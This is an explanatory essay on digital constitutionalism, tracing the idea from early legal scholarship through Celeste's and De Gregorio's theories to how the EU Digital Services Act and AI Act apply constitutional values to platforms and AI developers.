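# Digital constitutionalism: applying constitutional values to private digital and AI power

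## What is digital constitutionalism, and where did the idea come from?

Digital constitutionalism is the view that constitutional values should protect rights and limit power in the digital environment, including the power of private companies. The idea arose because constitutions mainly restrain states rather than companies. A person can usually challenge a government ban on her speech in court as a violation of her constitutional right to free expression. She often has no such claim against a social media company that suspends her account or ranks her posts so low that hardly anyone sees them, because the company is a private business and she accepted its terms of service when she signed up.

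### Constitutions and private power

A constitution is the set of basic rules that organises a political community, though not every country, the United Kingdom for example, collects them in one document. Constitutionalism is the body of ideas behind such rules. Edoardo Celeste's *Digital Constitutionalism* (2023) traces it to the end of the eighteenth century, when opponents of absolute monarchy argued that rulers should answer to a fundamental law and that no single person or body should make the laws, carry them out and judge disputes under them. Constitutionalism later came to include democracy and the protection of individual rights.

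Fundamental rights are the rights that constitutions guarantee, such as free expression, privacy and non-discrimination. The European Union sets out its own in the Charter of Fundamental Rights (the EU Charter), which became legally binding in 2009. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not name companies among those it binds, although courts have given some of its rights effect between private parties.

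Constitutional rights usually bind the state, which has a duty to make private parties respect them, for instance through employment or consumer law. The reason for this indirect arrangement is largely historical. When people wrote the first modern constitutions, the state was the dominant power, and it could command people who had never agreed to anything. A company's power rests on ownership and contract, and its customers can in principle leave. In the article *Digital constitutionalism*, Celeste (2019) concedes that private violations of rights are nothing new, but argues that they have become more likely. A few technology companies now control a substantial part of the daily life of an unprecedented number of people, and so can affect how those people exercise their rights.

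### From software licences to bills of rights

The concern behind digital constitutionalism is older than the term. In articles of 1999 and 2000, the legal scholar Brian Fitzgerald argued that software had become a kind of discourse, and that whoever writes it can shape how people speak and who they appear to be. He defined constitutionalism broadly, as the "regulation of power", so he could apply it to software engineers. He drew the rules from private law, which governs relations between individuals and companies, and from related fields: contract, competition, intellectual property and privacy law. He called the result "informational constitutionalism". On this view, a judge who strikes an unfair clause from a software licence is using ordinary law for a constitutional purpose. Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, points out that Fitzgerald left state power aside,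 partly because existing constitutions already constrained it. Celeste raises the practical objection that online services cross borders, so it can be hard to bring a company under one state's jurisdiction, and the laws of several states may conflict.

Berman (2000), in *Cyberspace and the State Action Debate*, approached the problem through constitutional law. He began with the argument of Lawrence Lessig, another American law professor, that computer code regulates behaviour much as law does. To keep cars out of a park, a city can pass a law and hire police officers to patrol, or it can build a wall. Online, code acts as the wall, and companies often write it. Berman's example was America Online, then a major internet provider. It could cut off a user whose chatroom posts it disliked, even if the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, would have protected those posts against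 the government.

In the United States, the obstacle is the state action doctrine, under which most constitutional rules apply only to government actors. The doctrine dates to an 1883 Supreme Court decision and rests on wording such as "No state shall" in the Fourteenth Amendment. The Constitution bars a state from excluding African Americans from public housing, for example, but does not restrict whom a private person admits to his home. In 1996, a federal district court applied the same reasoning online when it rejected a junk e-mail sender's claim that America Online was violating its First Amendment rights, because America Online was not a state actor.

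Critics had attacked the state action doctrine for decades by arguing that the line between public and private is incoherent, since the state enforces the contracts and property rights behind every private arrangement. Berman thought they might be right, but that neither judges nor most Americans would accept their argument. He proposed asking instead what a society gains when its courts debate its basic values, whoever holds the power in question. He called this "constitutive constitutionalism", because such debates help to constitute a national identity. His claim is more modest than later summaries suggest, including Celeste's, which presents him as extending constitutional adjudication to private actors. Berman offered no detailed framework for doing so and did not want every dispute turned into a constitutional battle. He asked only that people consider the cultural benefits of these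 debates when deciding how far the doctrine should reach.

The name "digital constitutionalism" came from Nicolas Suzor's 2010 doctoral thesis, which Fitzgerald supervised. Yilma counts just four uses of the term in the thesis, mostly outside the substantive chapters. Suzor used it to mean a project to limit private power in a way that would protect participants in "virtual communities" while leaving room for innovation and autonomy. He included social media, forums and chat rooms among these communities.

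Members of such a community are bound by a contract, so Suzor expected contract law to provide most of the limits on the company's power. Constitutional law would supply a standard for judging the company's rules and guide the development of contract law. A court could then ask whether a clause allowing a platform to expel anyone for any reason is acceptable in contract law that respects the rule of law, without having to hold that the platform is a government. Suzor (2016), in a draft also titled *Digital constitutionalism*, was less satisfied with the existing tools of contract law, which he thought could not properly express the concerns raised by users and others. He proposed judging platforms by rule-of-law values such as transparency, predictability, procedural fairness and consent.

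Vagias Karavas, also writing in 2010, used the same phrase for a process in which the state does much less. He discussed a 1999 case in which the regional court in Bonn, Germany, ordered the operator of a chat forum to readmit a user it had banned, because the operator had not set rules for the chat beforehand. The judges could have invoked freedom of expression, but they relied only on the principle of good faith in the civil code. Karavas read the decision as a push for online communities to write their own constitutions, which goes well beyond what the judges wrote. His reading drew on societal constitutionalism, the theory of the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner that spheres of society outside the state, such as markets or the media, develop their own constitutions.

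Meanwhile, activists had been writing declarations of rights for the internet since the 1990s. They wrote many more after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. Brazil passed a law on internet rights, the Marco Civil da Internet, in 2014. In Italy, a committee of politicians, academics, journalists and industry representatives drafted a Declaration of Internet Rights. Most such texts come from civil society groups and are not legally binding.

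Lex Gill, Dennis Redeker and Urs Gasser mapped these "Internet bills of rights" in a 2015 working paper and made "digital constitutionalism" the umbrella term for them. They saw the documents as "proto-constitutional" because they share the concerns of constitutions but do not rank above other law. Celeste reads the paper as addressing only the power of states, while Yilma thinks it also covers the power of companies. Gill, Redeker and Gasser named both in a revised version in 2018.

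Yilma credits the declarations with some influence on policy and points to United Nations resolutions on digital privacy that addressed encryption. But Snowden's revelations were pushing governments in the same direction, so the declarations' own effect is hard to isolate.

### Celeste's theory

By the late 2010s, one label therefore covered contract law, self-governing chat rooms and non-binding declarations. Celeste set out to fit these together, defining the concept as an "ideology that adapts the values of contemporary constitutionalism" to a society shaped by digital technology. He uses "ideology" neutrally to mean a structured set of values and ideals, without Marx's suggestion that people use it to deceive themselves. The values are the familiar ones of democracy, the rule of law and human rights, and "digital" only indicates where they apply. Since both states and companies can now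 violate or secure rights, Celeste saw no reason to limit the concept to one of them.

He then separated these values from the process that puts them into practice, which he called constitutionalisation. In the blog post *What is digital constitutionalism?*, Celeste (2018) gives the example of a statute that defends the rights of internet users. Digital constitutionalism is the set of values that led to the statute, and constitutionalisation is the process that turned those values into the statute.

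Scholars disagree about where that path begins. Celeste thinks it starts as soon as people work out constitutional principles for the digital world, even if no parliament or court has adopted them. Claudia Padovani and Mauro Santaniello, who study internet governance, treat the declarations as a necessary but not sufficient precondition. The difference is partly about wording, but it affects whether a charter written by a campaign group counts as constitution-making or advocacy. Celeste's early starting point also makes it easy for him to claim progress, though he admits that the number of Internet bills of rights suggests that society has not yet agreed on the content of specific norms.

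Celeste uses the idea of equilibrium to explain why constitutionalisation happens. Constitutional law has two functions, to protect fundamental rights and to balance powers, and a legal order is in equilibrium when its norms perform both. Digital technology disturbs this equilibrium by giving people new ways to exercise their rights, creating new threats to those rights, and putting great power in the hands of companies. The legal system responds with "counteractions", Celeste's term for new or amended norms meant to restore the balance.

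He matches a type of norm to each disturbance. Rulings that treat internet access as a condition of free expression, such as one by France's Constitutional Council in 2009, address the new means of exercising rights. Data protection law, which emerged after computers began to make large databases possible in the 1960s, addresses the new threats. For the balance of powers, his main examples are rules that require public bodies to publish information and open their documents. These rules restrain the state but do little about the corporate power that made this third disturbance alarming. His examples of norms that limit companies' power over users come largely from the companies' own rules.

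Celeste compares the sequence of disturbance and response to Newton's third law of motion. This overstates how reliable the response is, because a physical reaction is automatic and equal to the force that causes it, whereas some people have to write a legal norm and others have to enforce it, and either group may fail. The theory is plausible as an account of what constitutionalism requires, but it gives no reason to expect that those requirements will be met in time.

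The counteractions arise at several levels. Some are national, like the right to participate in the information society that Greece added to its constitution in 2001. Others, like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, come from regional or international organisations. Still others arise outside the state, including Internet bills of rights, technology companies' terms of service, and the decisions of arbitrators under ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. In some domain-name disputes, those arbitrators developed their own principle of free expression without citing any state's constitution.

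No source is sufficient alone. In his book, Celeste compares them to tiles in a mosaic, "each one compensating the shortcomings of the others". National constitutions struggle to deal with global companies, so norms appear elsewhere. Because a declaration has no legal force, almost anyone can help write it, and its writers can try out ideas that a legislature would not risk. When many declarations call for the same new right, they point to what Celeste calls "constitutional anaemia", where existing constitutional norms no longer match social reality. A legislature or court may then take up the idea.

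He borrows Teubner's account of how a principle moves between levels. One first generalises the principle by removing what belongs only to the state, then re-specifies it for the new setting. An easy example is due process, whose core is that those who hold power should give reasons and hear the other side before they punish. On a platform, that might become a notice explaining why the company removed a post and a way to appeal.

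The norms in the mosaic may not make up for one another's weaknesses, so any claim that they do has to be shown case by case. If a company ignores a declaration and no court has jurisdiction over the company, adding more texts does not close the gap.

### Four places to look for constitutional norms

After 2018, a second generation of scholars took up the term, many of them interested in courts and legislation. Celeste's 2025 chapter, *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, sorts the field by the sources in which scholars look for constitutional norms. The Bonn chat-room case shows how much the choice of source matters.

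Scholars who take the traditional approach look to constitutions and the courts that interpret them. In the Bonn case, they would find no ruling on freedom of expression. Scholars who take the functional and legal approach also stay within official law, but they focus on what a rule does, whatever its formal rank. They would say that the civil code's principle of good faith served a constitutional function in Bonn because it stopped the operator from expelling a user arbitrarily. Fitzgerald and Suzor take this approach, as does the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who gives a constitutional role to a set of EU regulations that includes the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

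A socio-legal author studies the forum's own rules, or their absence, instead of official law. Scholars of Internet bills of rights work in this way. Celeste, who calls his own approach holistic, studies all these sources and how they affect one another. For example, the court's use of good faith gives the operator a reason to publish rules, and users may then be able to hold the operator to them.

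Authors who use the term can therefore disagree about what counts as success. If a platform writes a right of appeal into its terms of service, a socio-legal scholar may see a new constitutional norm, while a traditional scholar would see one only once a court or a constitution required that right. Giovanni De Gregorio and Oreste Pollicino, two of the best-known European authors on the subject, fall under the traditional approach in Celeste's classification because they focus on how European constitutional law and its courts respond to digital power.

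## Why and how would constitutional law reach private companies?

A large social media company writes rules for hundreds of millions of people, decides who has broken them and carries out the penalty itself. De Gregorio thinks European constitutional law should respond, and his book *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2022) explains why. The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

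1. Constitutionalism exists to protect fundamental rights and to keep any power from escaping control.
2. Online platforms now perform functions like those of public authorities, such as making rules and settling disputes about people's rights.
3. Constitutional safeguards do not bind these companies by default.
4. Lawyers and lawmakers must therefore reframe constitutional law so that its values reach private power, though they need not replace it.

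The case for applying constitutional law to private companies rests mostly on comparing them to public authorities. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions about posts, looks much like a court, and Mark Zuckerberg once called Facebook "more like a government than a traditional company". But Facebook cannot jail or tax anyone, and users can close their accounts. De Gregorio replies that the largest platforms have become part of the infrastructure of social life, and that users have little power to negotiate the terms they accept and no vote on the rules. His argument is convincing for Google's search engine but much less so for a hobby forum. He says that a company's freedom can turn into power, but not how to tell when it has.

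He also argues that constitutional law is needed even though competition and consumer law already restrain companies, because those fields define power in economic terms, such as a large market share or a weak bargaining position. A platform could face plenty of competition and still silence people unfairly. He does not want new constitutional rights, and he thinks the attempts to write constitutions for the internet, including those in Brazil and Italy, produced no concrete solutions. Celeste views these attempts more favorably.

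De Gregorio believes Europe reacted first because its post-war constitutions put human dignity at their centre. In the 2004 *Omega* case, the EU's Court of Justice let the city of Bonn ban a laser game that simulated killing people, although the ban restricted trade between member states. Dignity can therefore outweigh a market freedom, but banning a game is very different from regulating deleted posts, and dignity alone is not enough to determine what a rule about them should contain.

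### Delegated and autonomous power

In *The Law of the Platforms*, the book's third chapter, De Gregorio classifies platforms' power by its source. One kind, delegated power, is power a company holds because public law makes it carry out a public task. Suppose a man tells a video site that a clip defames him. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a site hosting other people's material could be liable for it only if the site learned that it was unlawful and failed to remove it promptly. So the company had to decide whether the clip was defamatory, which is ordinarily a question for a judge. Deleting the clip was safer for the company, because it might have to pay damages if it wrongly kept the clip, while the directive gave the uploader no right to an explanation or an appeal if it wrongly deleted it.

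Autonomous power comes from a company's own terms of service, design and technology. When Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, while he was still president, they applied their own rules using systems they alone controlled. No statute or court order required them to suspend him.

Delegation also occurs in data protection. *From Classic to Digital Constitutionalism* (Grozdanovski, 2025), a review of the book, highlights the impact assessments that EU law requires before a company uses personal data in especially risky ways. The company itself weighs its plans against other people's rights, so it becomes what De Gregorio calls the "arbiter" of data protection.

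The two kinds of power are hard to separate in practice. A platform that receives a legal complaint about a racist post can delete the post under its own hate-speech rule without deciding whether it is illegal. De Gregorio accepts that the two kinds are connected and thinks delegation helped companies build up their autonomous power.

### From digital liberalism to legislation

*The Rise of European Digital Constitutionalism*, the book's second chapter, divides the history into three phases. De Gregorio calls the early, market-led phase digital liberalism. The E-Commerce Directive, which belongs to this phase, borrowed from American laws of the 1990s that shielded online services from liability for what their users posted. It also barred member states from making online services monitor everything they carried. European lawmakers wanted online trade to grow and saw hosting companies as passive.

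The Data Protection Directive of 1995 did put duties on companies, but one of its main purposes was to let personal data move freely between member states, and the EU proposed no full revision until 2012. De Gregorio objects that the liberal rules stayed in place after companies had begun to rank posts and profile their users, though he does not blame the lawmakers of 1995 for failing to foresee social media. Critics have since used this history against the theory, because it suggests that law itself helped to create private power.

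He calls the next phase judicial activism, in which judges adapted the old rules while legislators did little. The EU Charter, which became binding in December 2009, gave the Court of Justice a list of rights to test EU law against. In *Scarlet* (2011) and *Netlog* (2012), a Belgian copyright society wanted an internet provider and a social network to install filters that would check everything their users sent or stored. The Court refused because such filters would have interfered with the users' data protection and their freedom to receive and share information. They would also have violated the companies' freedom to conduct a business, which the Charter protects too.

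The dates fit De Gregorio's account less neatly than he suggests. He treats *Google France* (2010), in which the Court let a search engine keep its immunity for advertisements as long as its role was neutral, as typical of the economic outlook that came before the Charter took effect. He says much the same of *L'Oréal* (2011), which concerned sales on eBay. But the Charter was already binding when the Court decided both cases. It gave judges a new legal basis for their decisions, but it does not by itself explain when they began to use it.

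In the third phase, digital constitutionalism itself, legislators followed the Court. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, turned some of the Court's rulings into statute, and later EU laws on copyright and terrorist content added procedural safeguards for users. De Gregorio also places the Digital Services Act in this phase, though it was still a proposal when he wrote. The phase did not break completely with the past, because the data protection regulation still leaves companies to judge many of the risks themselves.

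### Pollicino and the courts

De Gregorio draws on Pollicino's 2021 book *Judicial Protection of Fundamental Rights on the Internet* to argue that courts took the lead when legislators failed to act. Three judgments of the Court of Justice are central to that account.

*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a directive that required telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, so that the police could use them against serious crime. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court struck down the whole directive because it interfered with privacy and data protection far more than was necessary. The directive covered people with no link to any crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the records. The ruling shows that the Court could use the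 Charter to strike down an entire digital law, but it restrained the public power of the EU's lawmakers, even though private companies held the data.

*Google Spain* came five weeks later. Mario Costeja González had found that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The Court held that Google was responsible under the Data Protection Directive for the personal data in its search results. Google had to remove links to inadequate, irrelevant or outdated information from the results of searches for a person's name, unless the public had a stronger interest in finding it. The newspaper could keep the notices online.

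This ruling bound a private company by interpreting an existing statute in the light of the Charter. It also gave Google the new public task of weighing one person's privacy against everyone else's access to information, at first with little guidance. De Gregorio therefore counts the case as an example of delegated power as well as a victory for fundamental rights. People whose requests Google rejects can complain to a data protection authority, but Google makes the first decision, and many will not take that step.

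In *Schrems I* (2015), Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian law student, objected to Facebook's transfer of his data from Ireland to the United States, where Snowden's revelations suggested that intelligence agencies could access it. The Irish regulator declined to investigate because the European Commission had decided in 2000 that companies in a scheme called Safe Harbour protected data adequately. The EU Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision and held that national regulators must examine such complaints themselves. The ruling bound those public bodies, but it also removed the legal basis on which thousands of companies had been sending data across the Atlantic.

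So only *Google Spain* imposed a duty on a company directly. The other two cases are good evidence that European judges would enforce the Charter against public authorities in digital matters, but weaker evidence that courts can control private power.

### Four legal routes to a company

Horizontal effect is the application of fundamental rights between private parties. When this effect is direct, a person can invoke a constitutional right in court against a company or another individual without needing a statute. In 2018 the Court of Justice allowed Vera Egenberger, who had no religious affiliation, to invoke the Charter's ban on religious discrimination against a German Protestant organisation that had rejected her for a job reserved for church members. The Court has refused direct horizontal effect to some other Charter rights, including workers' right to information and consultation,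 and had not extended it to free expression when De Gregorio wrote.

Indirect horizontal effect works through ordinary law. For example, when a user sues a platform for breach of contract, the judge interprets open-ended terms such as "good faith" in light of the constitution. The claim remains a contract claim, but the fundamental right helps determine which clauses the contract may include.

People can also sue the state for failing in its duty to protect them from one another. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, considered such a claim in *Appleby* (2003), after a private shopping centre in northern England stopped campaigners from collecting signatures inside. The campaigners lost because they could still reach people in other ways, but the judges accepted that the state might have to step in if a ban on entering private property made free expression impossible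 in practice. By that standard, a person banned by Facebook would struggle to win as long as she could speak effectively elsewhere.

The remaining route is legislation, which sets duties in advance for every company it covers.

De Gregorio regards horizontal effect as a useful first step but a poor general solution. Courts apply it case by case, after the harm is done, and in many European countries judges need not follow earlier rulings, so neither users nor companies can be sure what the next court will require. Nearly any private dispute can also be described as a clash of fundamental rights. He considers limiting horizontal effect to tasks the state delegates, reasoning that the state's obligations should follow the task. That is sensible in principle, but a platform could avoid those obligations by deleting a post under its own terms rather than under the law.

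He prefers legislation on procedure, based on the state's duty to protect, that would require reasons for a deletion and a way to challenge it. The constitution then provides the reason for the statute and a standard for judging it, while the statute binds the companies. Others would rely more on judges. HIIG's *Content moderation on digital platforms* (2023), from a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, summarises a doctoral thesis that explores a stronger horizontal effect for free expression.

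### Facebook before the German Federal Court of Justice

Two rulings of 29 July 2021 show how the indirect route works. In August 2018 Facebook had deleted posts by two German users under its hate speech rules and temporarily suspended their accounts. One user had written that migrants could murder and rape in Germany without anyone caring. The other, commenting on a video of a man of migrant background refusing to let a policewoman check him, had written that "these people" would never integrate and were good only for crimes such as murder and theft. The court did not treat the posts as criminal.

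The users relied on freedom of expression. Facebook also had constitutional rights, above all the freedom to pursue its business, and an interest in keeping its service attractive to other users and advertisers. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that Facebook's size did not make it subject to the constitution in the same way as the state. But German contract law invalidates standard terms that put the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage contrary to good faith, and the judges decided what was unreasonable by weighing the rights on both sides.

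The court found Facebook's terms on deletion and suspension invalid because they guaranteed no fair procedure. The terms had to promise that Facebook would tell users about a deletion, at least afterwards, and, except in a few narrowly defined cases, would warn them before suspending their accounts. They also had to promise that Facebook would give reasons each time, let the user respond, and then make a fresh decision. Since the terms promised none of this, the court ordered Facebook to restore the posts.

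Facebook kept most of its power over content. It could still prohibit speech that German law allows, including hate speech that isn't a crime, if it had an objective reason for the rule and did not apply it arbitrarily. It could therefore delete the same posts again after adding notice and a hearing to its terms.

The Bonn court relied on good faith alone in 1999, but the judges in 2021 said openly that fundamental rights shaped what good faith required. The 2021 ruling supports De Gregorio's claim that existing law can restrain a platform without treating it as a government. It also supports his doubts about litigation, because the users needed three years to win a ruling on one company's terms under one country's law.

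### Why the American answer differs

American users' constitutional claims against platforms usually fail under the state action doctrine, before a court considers whether the platform acted fairly. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that even a private organisation running New York's public access television channels was not a state actor. *The Road Ahead of European Digital Constitutionalism*, the last chapter of De Gregorio's book, notes that American courts later used the decision in favour of platforms. A federal appeals court did so in 2020, in a case that the conservative media organisation PragerU had brought against YouTube.

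*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) shows that the First Amendment can also protect a platform against regulation. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include such platforms, challenged them. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full scope. But a majority explained that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, as Facebook does, is making its own expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinions. The majority left open whether this protection extends to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

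The Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to explain their decisions to users, much as the German judges had required of Facebook. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider whether these requirements would unduly burden the platforms' own expression. In the United States, therefore, a duty that German judges derived partly from the user's free speech may conflict with the company's free speech.

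In *The quadrangular shape of the geometry of digital power(s)*, Pollicino (2023) traces the difference to the values that judges on each side of the Atlantic bring to technology. De Gregorio goes further and suggests that the American approach could be another form of digital constitutionalism. This makes the term too broad. If it includes a system that largely leaves private power alone, it no longer means that constitutional values should limit that power.

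### The "third way" and AI developers

De Gregorio uses the United States as his example of leaving digital services to the market and China as his example of state control. He thinks the EU can take a "third way" by combining legislation with co-regulation. Under co-regulation, public law sets the values and procedures, and companies work out the details under the supervision of courts and regulators. His model is the General Data Protection Regulation, which sets out what companies must protect and leaves them some choice about how. He also suggests regulating the largest platforms somewhat like public utilities, so that Amazon, for instance, might have to treat all retailers equally.

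De Gregorio extends this approach to artificial intelligence. He considers voluntary ethics codes insufficient because a company that writes its own code also decides what counts as good behaviour. He relies instead on a 2020 recommendation of the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental human rights organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs. Under the recommendation, those who design, develop or sell algorithmic systems should exercise human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways a system could harm people's rights and acting on what they find. He also supports algorithmic impact assessments and high standards for explaining how systems reach their results, and he cites the recommendation's view that trade secrets should not prevent transparency. The recommendation is not legally binding, so these duties need legislation to make them enforceable.

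De Gregorio admits that strict safeguards could put European developers at a disadvantage and that the EU might end up accepting technical standards set elsewhere. He expects the EU's approach to prove worthwhile in the long run, but his legal argument cannot establish this forecast. Co-regulation also brings back a problem he found in data protection. A developer that assesses its own system must weigh other people's rights against its own commercial interests. The assessment protects those people only if someone outside the company can check it and demand changes.

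He was unsure how well the proposed AI Act fitted his theory. The proposal had the Commission define levels of risk from above and, unlike the data protection regulation, did not focus on protecting individuals. He still counted it as part of the third way because it aimed both to promote AI in the European market and to protect fundamental rights. Almost any EU technology law would qualify on that basis, since almost all declare both aims.

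## How far do the Digital Services Act and the AI Act carry out the idea?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the AI Act of 2024 both state that they protect fundamental rights. A better test of whether they carry out digital constitutionalism is what they require of companies and what a person can do when a company fails to comply. Even if the laws pass this test, that doesn't show that the scholars influenced them, since lawmakers can arrive at the same rules for other reasons.

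### Influence or agreement?

De Gregorio thinks the DSA fits his theory very well. The page *Giovanni De Gregorio* on Diritti Comparati, an Italian comparative law site, carries an article whose title calls the DSA a "paradigmatic example" of European digital constitutionalism. But this classification doesn't show that his theory influenced the law's drafters.

Pollicino has the best-documented role. In 2022 he served as "honest broker", a neutral go-between, while platforms and other signatories rewrote the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. The European Commission (2022) announced that the signatories had contracted him and a consultancy to help with the drafting, but he writes in his university profile, *Oreste Pollicino*, that the Commission appointed him. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the DSA. A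 leading advocate of digital constitutionalism therefore helped to produce what is now part of the DSA's system, although the code is voluntary and he did not write the DSA.

Pollicino also represented Italy at the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights from 2020 to 2025, and SDA Bocconi's *Oreste Pollicino* records that he took part in the Council of Europe's committee on AI. The Commission has chosen him for a group of experts on AI contracts, according to Ripamonti's *New Appointment at the European Commission for Oreste Pollicino*. These posts gave him access to policymakers, but they do not show that any article of the DSA or the AI Act draws on his scholarship.

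Officials' use of the older Internet bills of rights is better documented. Celeste (2025), in *Digital Constitutionalism, EU Digital Sovereignty Ambitions*, describes how the Commission's research service analysed thirty of them while preparing the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the EU institutions adopted in December 2022. The declaration is not legally binding, and only five of its twenty-four articles set out rights. Just one of those, a right not to be subject to unlawful online surveillance, develops what the EU Charter already contains. The EU had adopted the DSA two months earlier, so the declaration cannot have led to it.

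Both laws also draw on sources other than digital constitutionalism. Before the Digital Services Act, a 2019 EU regulation aimed at fair commerce already required platforms to give the businesses that trade on them reasons for restrictions, a complaints system and access to mediators. The AI Act borrows much of its structure from product-safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer must show that a lift or a toy meets technical requirements before selling it, and market surveillance authorities can order a dangerous one off the market.

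The theory and the laws agree on many points, and one of the theory's main authors had access to policymakers, but this evidence does not show that the theory shaped the laws. Even the extent of the agreement was still an open research question when *Mapping the values of digital constitutionalism* (Pereira, 2024) set out the theory's core values so that later work could assess whether EU law had followed them.

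### What happens to a removed post

Suppose a nurse posts a photograph of an injured protester, and a large social network deletes it under its own rule against graphic violence. In De Gregorio's terms, the network has used autonomous power.

Article 14(4) of the DSA requires the network to enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to the rights of everyone involved, including the nurse's freedom of expression under the EU Charter. The statute therefore brings a Charter right into a private contract without a court first having to rule on horizontal effect. But the network only has to consider her freedom of expression, and may still decide that its rule should prevail. It can also still write most of its own rules.

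Under Article 17, the network must give the nurse its reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. It must tell her which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how she can challenge the decision. It would owe her the same explanation if it left the photograph up but ranked it lower in other people's feeds. The duty applies whether the network considers the photograph illegal or merely against its terms, so the network cannot escape it by relying on its own rules instead of the law, as it could if constitutional duties covered only delegated tasks.

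The nurse then has at least six months to complain to the network free of charge. Article 20 requires the network to reverse its decision if her complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so the network may not leave the answer entirely to software. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20.

If the network rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide and may charge her no more than a nominal fee. If it sides with her, the network must pay the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. But the decision is not binding, so the network does not have to restore the photograph.

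She would normally have to go to court to force the network to restore the photograph, and she can do so at any stage. Article 54 also lets her claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but few people lose enough from one deleted photograph to justify a lawsuit. She can also complain to her national regulator, which can penalise a company for breaking the rules but does not decide individual appeals.

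The DSA gives users across the EU much of the procedural protection that two German users had to sue Facebook to obtain. Unlike the German court's ruling, it has no general requirement that platforms hear users before suspending their accounts.

### Harm that no single decision causes

A platform can also do harm without removing anything. If its ranking system keeps showing teenage girls videos about extreme dieting, the platform has not restricted anyone's post, so it owes nobody a statement of reasons.

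Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess how their design, algorithms and rules could spread illegal content, damage fundamental rights, distort elections, or harm public health or children. They must also do so before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as changing their ranking systems.

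These articles reach further into autonomous power than the complaint procedures do, because they cover the design of the service. They also make the company the first to decide how to balance its users' rights against one another, a role that worried De Gregorio in data protection. The DSA does provide outside checks. The company must pay for an independent audit each year and publish the main findings, and approved researchers can request data to study the risks. The Commission can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

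The parents of one of those girls have no procedure for demanding a different ranking system, and in practice changing the system depends mostly on the Commission. They could try to claim compensation under Article 54, but they would have to show that a flawed risk assessment or a missing safeguard caused their daughter's injury.

### Who must do what under the AI Act

The AI Act calls a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name a "provider", and an organisation that uses one a "deployer". Article 5 binds both. It prohibits practices including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also bans software that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

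The AI Act places most of the duties for high-risk systems on the provider. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, must manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Before selling the software, the company must show that it meets these requirements. An employer that uses the software must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee it and tell applicants about its use.

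Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to the theory. It requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to a regulator, but they do not need its approval. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this duty; the European Parliament added it during negotiations.

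The duty to make the assessment covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants has to make one, but an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants does not. Outside credit and insurance, the duty therefore applies only to organisations that perform public tasks, which leaves out much of the private power that digital constitutionalism is about.

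If a decision that relied on a high-risk system significantly affects a rejected applicant, Article 86 of the AI Act lets her ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone can also report a breach to a market surveillance authority. But the Act creates no right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI and withdrew it in 2025, as Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) recounts. To seek compensation, the applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on discrimination or data protection.

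Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks at EU level, including those to fundamental rights. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces these duties. Companies that build products on the model have an express right to complain to the Office, but people harmed by its output do not.

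### Enforcement so far

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's blue checkmark, which users could buy, could mislead others about whether X had verified an account. It also found that X's archive of advertisements was inadequate and that its barriers to researchers' access to public data were unlawful. The rules X broke protect users from deception and help outsiders monitor platforms. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the DSA, but not yet how it will enforce the duties closest to digital constitutionalism, those to remove posts fairly and give proper weight to free expression, because it did not penalize X for breaching them.

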